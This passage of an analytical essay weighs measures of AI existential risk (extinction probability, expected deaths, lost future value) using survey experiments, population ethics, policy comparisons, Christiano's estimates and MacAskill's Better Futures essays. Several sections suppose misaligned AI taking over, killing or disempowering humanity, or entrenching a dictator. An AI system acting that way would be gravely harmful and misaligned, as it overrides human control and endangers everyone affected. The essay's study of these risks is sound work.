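The percentages in the table also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order. In the control version, that was 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students. Some may have misread the question, but others may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in the ruins. People with that view would disagree most strongly with the idea that extinction is the worst outcome.

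### How beliefs about the future change the answer

The same proportions of people die in the control and utopia versions, but the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad was higher in the utopia version, by 53 percentage points among British participants and 48 points among Americans. The researchers assigned people at random, so the groups should have had similar values on average, and the difference must come from what they read about the future.

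Schubert and colleagues conclude that, without prompting, people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. In the salience version of their study, a short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this conclusion.

The reminder also told participants that humanity could recover, which the control version left open. Some participants in the control version may therefore have agreed with Parfit about values but expected the first catastrophe to ruin civilisation permanently, so that the last deaths would add little to the loss of humanity's future.

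The utopia version changed several things at once. Participants read that the population would return to its original size, that the future world would be much happier, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone who cared only about science or music would have had as much reason to respond to this version as a total utilitarian. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs about the future affect people's judgements of extinction, but it doesn't show which feature of the future they care about.

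The researchers asked about zebras and about sterilisation to weaken people's focus on immediate harm. More people found extinction uniquely bad in these versions, though the effect of sterilisation among Americans fell just short of statistical significance. The zebra result may instead reflect that people care about zebras mainly as a species, much as Frick values humanity for its own sake, and so see losing the last zebras as a different kind of loss. In the sterilisation version, more than half of both groups still thought the first difference was greater, even though nobody died. That may be because being unable to have children is itself a serious harm, and the first difference involves four times as many people suffering it as the second.

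No version described a miserable future, but the survey of 183 Americans gives some idea of how people might respond to one. The better participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be. This correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.22 for the belief that an extra happy person makes the world better. Expectations about the future therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how bad people thought extinction was, and beliefs about adding happy people for about 5%. Correlations can't show what caused what, but these suggest that two people with the same population axiology could judge extinction very differently because one is more hopeful about the future.

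Among people who work to reduce existential risk, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, even without a description of utopia. That figure comes from only 28 people, all of whom had already made existential risk their main cause. Still, it suggests that specialists and ordinary voters may both want to prevent extinction but disagree about why it deserves special attention.

In the experiments, whether most people found extinction uniquely bad depended on what they had read about the future. This is some evidence that its special badness depends on a view about the future's value.

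### Judgements about adding happy and unhappy people

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested whether ordinary people think an extra happy person makes the world better. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and to judge the effect of adding one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), the average rating was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one.

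Those averages are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, so participants didn't share Narveson's view that possible misery counts but possible happiness doesn't. A second experiment, with 369 people, had similar results for a world that began empty and for one that already held 10 billion people, though the effects were weaker in the populated world. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were both morally relevant, and 15% thought only the suffering was.

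These results suggest that many people would see some loss in a gentle extinction, but they don't show that the public is total utilitarian. Another experiment asked people to choose between two happy civilisations that would both last for millions of years. On average, people preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. The choice was about how many people live at any one time, so someone could prefer the smaller civilisation and still want humanity to last as long as possible.

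People also gave suffering extra weight when they judged whole populations. In an experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants thought on average that about 62% of a population had to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence, even though they were told that the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense. The most common answer, however, was 51%. If 55% of future people would be happy and the rest equally unhappy, someone who required 62% would see Being Extinct as an improvement, while someone who required 51% would see it as a loss.

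People seem to demand even more happiness when they imagine creating the population themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding that people wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. The centre campaigns for giving priority to suffering. The finding also concerns the act of creating a world rather than the value of the outcome, so it doesn't show that people would welcome extinction.

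Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* presents two independent reviews of the research, which give reasons to interpret these averages carefully. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence in the finding that people value adding a happy person as much as they dislike adding an unhappy one, because he expects the answers to depend on which populations people are comparing. The other reviewer, who is anonymous, objects that an average of conflicting moral views may be a view that nobody holds. This reviewer also notes that in one experiment fewer than half of the participants recognised that two populations contained the same total happiness. Some answers may therefore reflect arithmetic mistakes rather than views about value.

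### The reasons people give

Coleman and colleagues asked people in one of their American samples to rate the strength of listed reasons why extinction might be good or bad. The highest-rated reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying.

An equivalence theorist can accept only the pain as a reason extinction would be bad. The loss of progress is closer to Knutzen's concern for unfinished projects than to a sum of welfare. The duty to future generations is ambiguous, because someone might think we must protect the people who will exist without thinking we must ensure that anyone does.

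These answers don't necessarily conflict with the control version of Parfit's comparison, where most people apparently gave the lost future less weight than the deaths. A list that mentions human progress may remind people of the future, as the salience version did. People can also think the loss of progress is a strong reason without thinking it outweighs billions of deaths.

Many people mention the future when they explain why extinction concerns them, and they seem to value it for more than one reason. Campaigners therefore can't say that the public is concerned only about the pain and deaths, regardless of what the future would be worth.

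### Why agreement doesn't make a judgement value-free

Even if every participant had called extinction bad, that would still be a value judgement. Everyone in a waiting room may agree that it is too hot, but if they all came to love the heat, they would stop calling it too hot even though the thermometer still read 31 degrees. Similarly, the truth of "no humans remain alive" doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but people agree that "extinction is bad" only as long as they share the values behind it.

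People may call a claim neutral because it contains no value judgement or because hardly anyone disputes it. A survey can show only the second kind of neutrality, and only among the people it reaches. That may be enough for a government, since democracies often base laws on values that most citizens share.

Cremer and Kemp want more research of this kind, with public deliberation as well as surveys. They think experts need strong arguments before they dismiss the public's moral intuitions, but accept that a view's popularity doesn't show whether it is right. Parfit could therefore be correct even though only about a fifth of the public agreed with him without prompting. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that careful thought might lead more people to that view.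 That is possible, but people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many ways besides how carefully they think about extinction.

Agreement that extinction is bad can also change while the definition of extinction stays the same. If the link between hope and concern about extinction is causal, a generation that lost faith in the future would be less likely to call extinction bad.

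## Which assumptions each measure needs, and when they give different advice

An analyst can state the probability of extinction, say that it would be bad, or rank it above other things AI might do. The five objections to the value-loss measure apply more strongly to some of these claims than to others.

| Objection to the value-loss measure | Stating a probability of extinction | Calling extinction bad | Ranking extinction above other harms |
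|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a population axiology | Not at all. Counting survivors requires no view about unborn people. | In weaker form. The deaths are enough to condemn a violent end, but not a gentle one. | In full, if the reason is the lives that extinction prevents. In weaker form, if the reason is like Frick's or Knutzen's. |
| It needs a scale and a benchmark | Not at all. Extinction either happens or doesn't. | In weaker form. Extinction only has to be worse than survival, but survival could go well or badly. | In weaker form. A rough order of outcomes is sometimes enough. |
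| It must choose whose values to use | In weaker form. Values guide the choice of event and the meaning of "human", but not the count. | In weaker form. Most people agree, but a sizeable minority don't. | In full. People disagree about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be by comparison. |
| It depends on guesses about the far future | Not at all, if the forecast has a near deadline such as 2100. | In weaker form. The guesses matter only to people whose reason is the lost future. | In full. The order depends on whether survivors would recover and how long a regime would last. |
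| It trades present deaths against possible lives | Not at all. A probability doesn't recommend anything. | Not at all. Someone can call extinction bad without saying what we should give up to prevent it. | In full, and more severely than for the value-loss measure. |

People usually raise the objection about trading away present lives against analysts who measure lost value. In the earlier example, such an analyst would accept four billion deaths to prevent a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of losing the whole future, but not to prevent a rise of 0.01 points. An analyst who looks only at the probability of extinction gives the four billion deaths no weight, and so would accept them to prevent a rise of even a millionth of a point.

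### A ranking instead of a scale

Defenders of the extinction framing can reply that it needs much weaker assumptions than the value-loss measure. An analyst has to say how much worse each outcome is than the others to calculate value loss, but she can rank extinction last just by saying that it is worse than the rest.

*Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, shows that the difference is large. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. An analyst places any other outcome on this scale by comparing it with a gamble between those two. For example, a permanent dictatorship is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

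These comparisons produce consistent numbers only for moral views that meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if freedom is better than tyranny and tyranny is better than extinction, freedom is better than extinction.
- Continuity: if tyranny falls between freedom and extinction, some gamble between freedom and extinction is exactly as good as tyranny.
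- Independence: adding the same chance of some further outcome to two prospects doesn't change which is better.

Forethought accepts that a reasonable view could violate these conditions, for example by treating some outcomes as impossible to compare. Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity doesn't necessarily violate them, because it limits what people may choose, while the scale measures only which prospect is better.

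Even people who accept the conditions may dislike what they imply. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, MacAskill describes a happy, free and peaceful society that never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. Humans could perhaps reach 10²² stars. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, this society has less than one part in 10²² of the possible value. It would then be worse than a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction but has a one in 10²² chance of filling all those stars with an ideal society. MacAskill calls that "wild", but he thinks the views on which value levels off have serious problems too.

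A person can be quite sure that extinction is worse than dictatorship, and dictatorship worse than freedom, without knowing how much worse each is. Sometimes the ranking is enough to choose between policies. Suppose a licensing law would leave a 5% chance of extinction and a 12% chance of permanent dictatorship, while a voluntary code would leave chances of 8% and 10%. The law gives a lower chance of extinction and a lower total chance of either disaster (17% against 18%). Anyone who accepts the ranking should therefore prefer the law, however large they think the gaps between the outcomes are.

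### Extinction against dictatorship

The ranking is not enough when one policy makes extinction less likely but dictatorship much more likely. Suppose policy A leaves a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of permanent dictatorship, while policy B leaves a 5% chance of extinction and a 25% chance of permanent dictatorship. Policy B might put all advanced AI under one government, which would make accidents less likely but dictatorship more likely.

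The extinction probability favours B. The ranking favours neither, because B has the lower chance of extinction but A has the lower chance of either disaster (15% against 30%). To decide, we need to know how bad the dictatorship is. If extinction destroys all of the future's value and the dictatorship destroys a fraction x of it, the expected losses are:

- Policy A: 10% + (5% × x)
- Policy B: 5% + (25% × x)

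A and B both lose 11.25% when x is 0.25. If the dictatorship destroys more than a quarter of the future's value, A is better. With the earlier figure of 90%, A loses 14.5% and B loses 27.5%.

Someone who ranks policies by extinction probability alone drops the terms containing x, which is the same as setting x to zero. She is still assigning values to outcomes, because she counts extinction as a total loss and every outcome with survivors as no loss. She would therefore prefer a policy with a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of permanent dictatorship to one with a 5.1% chance of extinction and a 94.9% chance of freedom. Few people who speak of extinction risk would accept this, but it follows if they choose policies by extinction probability alone.

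A person can prefer A without caring about future generations. An equivalence theorist can ask how large a chance of immediate, painless death she would accept to escape a lifetime under the regime. If she would accept more than a one in four chance, and thinks other people's interests are similar, then x is above 0.25 for her as well. On critical-level views, x may be above 1, because the dictatorship could be worse than extinction. Support for B comes mainly from people who think life under the regime would be nearly as good as life without it, or who care much more about whether the species survives than about how its members live.

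The threshold of a quarter is specific to this example. It is the extinction risk that B removes (5 points) divided by the dictatorship risk that B adds (20 points). If B added 6 points of dictatorship risk instead, A would be better only if x exceeded five sixths, and many more people would choose B.

### Extinction against a recoverable disaster

Suppose policy C leaves a 4% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people but from which humanity recovers. Policy D leaves a 6% chance of extinction and no other risk. C is better by extinction probability, but D is better by expected deaths. C's expected death toll is 13.9% of the population (4% from extinction plus 9.9% from the other catastrophe), compared with 6% for D. With eight billion people, that is about 1.1 billion expected deaths under C and 480 million under D.

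The value-loss measure can support either policy. On the total view, the 99% catastrophe destroys almost none of the future's value if recovery is complete and Sagan's 500 trillion people are still to come. C then loses about 4% and D loses 6%, which favors C. If the survivors' future would be more than a fifth worse than it would have been without the catastrophe, C's loss rises by over 2 percentage points and D becomes the better policy. Someone who counts only people alive today will also prefer D.

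The table compares the measures on both pairs of policies. It uses the total view and assumes that a dictatorship destroys 90% of the future's value but kills nobody, and that the world fully recovers from the 99% catastrophe.

| Measure | A against B | C against D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 10% against 5%: choose B | 4% against 6%: choose C |
| Expected share of people killed | 10% against 5%: choose B | 13.9% against 6%: choose D |
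| Expected share of the future's value lost | 14.5% against 27.5%: choose A | About 4% against 6%: choose C |

A government that used the extinction probability would therefore agree with total utilitarians on the second pair and disagree with them on the first. Its choice of C would be especially hard to call neutral, because C has more than twice as many expected deaths among people alive today as D, and the obvious justification for choosing it is that D puts the whole future at greater risk. On Sagan's figures, preferring C for that reason requires counting each possible future person as at least about 1/16,000 of a present death, which an equivalence theorist would not do.

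### Christiano's two numbers

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has given separate estimates for deaths and for lasting damage. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets them out:

- He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. This consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs go on to build.
- He puts the chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete at 20%. A takeover accounts for 11 points of this, and causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism for the other 9.
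- He puts the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period at 46%. This adds together the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

Christiano's 20% is his probability that most humans die, meaning more than half, so his probability of extinction must be 20% or lower. His 46% is his probability that humanity's future is ruined, and at least 26 points of it cover outcomes in which most people are still alive. Reporting only his probability of extinction would therefore omit more than half of the 46%.

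Priorities may also depend on which number is used. Halving the 15% risk from other mistakes would cut the chance of a ruined future by 7.5 points but prevent none of the mass deaths in his estimate. Halving the 9% risk of deaths without a takeover would cut the chance of a ruined future and the chance of mass death by 4.5 points each.

Adding a value judgement changes the total again. If all these outcomes destroy all of the future's value, the expected loss is 46%. If the ones most people survive destroy only half of it, the expected loss is 33%. News reports can blur such distinctions. For example, Futurism quoted Christiano as telling a podcast there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead, which combines the two kinds of disaster in one number.

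A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* objects that futures don't divide neatly into good ones and irreversibly damaged ones. For example, an AI might keep an immortal dictator in power for a thousand years before he changes his mind and humanity goes on to a wonderful future. Humanity survives, and a regime that eventually ends destroys almost none of a long future's value, so this outcome scores at or near zero on both measures. But with eight billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, about 100 billion people would live under the dictator.

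### MacAskill on surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's essays treat the disagreement as a question of where to spend money and effort. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates Surviving, the chance that we avoid a nearly worthless future, from Flourishing, the value of the future if we do avoid one. He measures Flourishing as a share of the value of the best feasible future. He illustrates this with figures close to his own views, 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which give the future an expected value of 8% of the best feasible one.

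Removing every threat to survival would raise that 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Just raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ending all risk to survival.

The result doesn't depend on those exact numbers. Perfect survival adds F − SF and perfect flourishing adds S − SF, where S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, so perfect flourishing adds more whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill points out that with Flourishing at 10%, the chance of catastrophe this century would have to reach 90% before perfect survival added as much.

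Even if survival is worth a great deal and extinction nothing, a project's value need not be proportional to how much it raises the chance of survival. The LessWrong post *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival Is Unlikely* shows this, though its author thinks people who reason that it must be proportional won't go badly wrong. Suppose one project raises the chance of survival from MacAskill's 80% to 81%. Another raises it only to 80.5%, but also raises the value of surviving futures from 10% to 10.2%. The first brings the expected value to 8.1%, and the second to slightly over 8.2%.

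Preventing catastrophes may also do less good than it appears to, because a world on the brink of catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well or badly run. In a well-run world, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. If we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, the odds are 38 to 2 that our world is badly run. The expected value of the future we saved is therefore 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% we would have assumed beforehand.

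However, MacAskill's measure has the usual difficulties of a numerical scale, one of which affects what counts as survival. Forethought treats any future worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one as a failure to survive, whether or not anyone is alive in it. In the earlier example, the dictatorship was worth 10 units and the best feasible future 10,000, so the dictatorship is exactly at that threshold. If it were worth 12 units, it would count as survival, and its badness would be counted as poor flourishing instead.

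Human extinction might not destroy all of the future's value either. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if only humans died out. Suppose there were a 60% chance of one as good as ours. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals would then destroy 40% of the future's expected value, while an AI that wiped out all life and built nothing worthwhile would destroy 100%. A measure that counts only human extinctions would treat the two as equal. Mogensen is more pessimistic, because he doubts that evolution would often produce a culture that accumulates technology as ours has.

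MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is tractability, or how much progress people can make. If nobody knows how to make a good future better, it doesn't help that the possible gain is 36 times as large. He therefore claims only that work on Flourishing is about as important as work on Surviving. *The Case for Trying to Make Good Futures Better*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that improving good futures is the better use of extra effort. Its author says the series dramatically changed their mind.

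### The 2025 forum debate

The same forum had already held a debate on the question, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants voted on whether the next talented person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving the futures in which we survive.

A footnote in the *Discussion Thread* defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and lived on would not have caused extinction. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote some of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, therefore put the chance of extinction this century far below 1%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put it at about 90% without a moratorium, because he expects AI to wipe out all other life and doesn't think our AI successors would count as life or matter morally. They may well disagree about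 how dangerous AI is, but their estimates also differ because they counted different outcomes as extinction.

One participant in the *Discussion Thread* said that almost all work on existential risk from AI was about improving futures in which "we" survive, even if every human died. Someone whose only aim was to stop AI from killing people could therefore have voted for either side. When Toby Tremlett, the debate's organiser, suggested counting a takeover by an unconscious AI as extinction, another participant complained that this would build a moral judgement into the question.

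In Tremlett's symposium, a participant called OscarD argued that more people will help to prevent extinction than to improve the far future. This makes preventing extinction easier to work on, but improving the future more neglected. MacAskill agreed and thought that the neglect mattered more. David Moss added that the wider support for preventing extinction might not extend to particular projects, since promoting democracy might be more popular than reducing risks from AI, although his team's early research didn't suggest this.

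Mogensen and MacAskill also disagreed about whether improvements would last. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can undo a change in society's values unless something locks it in. MacAskill thinks lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, for example because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. Neither had much evidence, but a donor choosing between the two kinds of work has to take a view.

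Tyler John, another member of the panel, called attempts to change humanity's long-term path "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, though he admitted that this was cynical and oversimplified. This criticism applies less to preventing extinction, which leaves later generations free to choose their own path. But it still applies if the means of preventing extinction is policy B, which gives somebody a great deal of power.

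### Reporting several outcomes

Analysts can avoid some of these confusions by giving a separate probability for each outcome. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about a book on AI and extinction, and asked for a single probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. If someone's answer rose from 20% to 30% after the talk, she might have become more afraid of dying or of living under an AI's control. Readers could not tell from the combined figure whether she was likely to support policy A or B.

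*Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reply to the same book, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, and about 8% that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Its author also thinks that most of the value we stand to lose lies elsewhere. Separating the causes of disaster helps someone choose between technical research and laws against misuse. But each figure combines killing with disempowerment, so neither helps with the choice between A and B.

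For that choice, an analyst could report the four probabilities and say that A is better if a permanent dictatorship would destroy more than a quarter of the future's value, and B if it would destroy less. She wouldn't have to say how much it would destroy. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise separate the size of a loss from its probability, and think that putting a number on the loss requires explicit choices about values. They also want any probability of extinction to come with its deadline, its definition and its assumptions about how people will use AI.

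Reporting outcomes separately still involves value judgements, including which outcomes to list. A list of extinction, collapse and dictatorship omits merely disappointing futures, where MacAskill expects most of the loss. Forethought illustrates how large that loss could be by treating the future's value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum. Anyone who thinks comfort and freedom are enough for an excellent future will reject that model and see no need to add disappointing futures to the list.

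Other people would add different lines. Forethought observes that, on many common moral views, the present world is a moral catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the destruction of ecosystems, and socialists to extreme inequality. Each group might want to know whether AI would make the harm it objects to permanent, even if it doesn't consider that harm worse than extinction.

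Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the outcomes. "Permanent dictatorship" could mean a regime that bans elections and otherwise leaves people alone, or one that tortures them. Suppose the dictatorships that might follow policy A would destroy 90% of the future's value, and the milder ones that might follow policy B only 10%. A's expected loss is still 14.5%, but B's falls from 27.5% to 7.5%, so B is now better. An analyst who reported only the chance of "dictatorship" would have left out the difference in severity that makes B better.

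Somebody also has to weigh the outcomes when a government chooses a policy. A minister who receives four probabilities and can adopt only one policy has to give x a value, and if she considers only which policy has the lower chance of extinction, she has set x to zero.

The judgement she needs may be easier to make than critics of the value-loss measure suppose. To choose between A and B, she only has to decide whether the dictatorship would be at least a quarter as bad as everyone dying, not exactly where it falls between extinction and the best feasible future. She could put that question to a citizens' assembly. To choose between C and D, she would have to ask the assembly how much extra danger people alive today should bear for the sake of people who might live later, and she should expect much less agreement on that.
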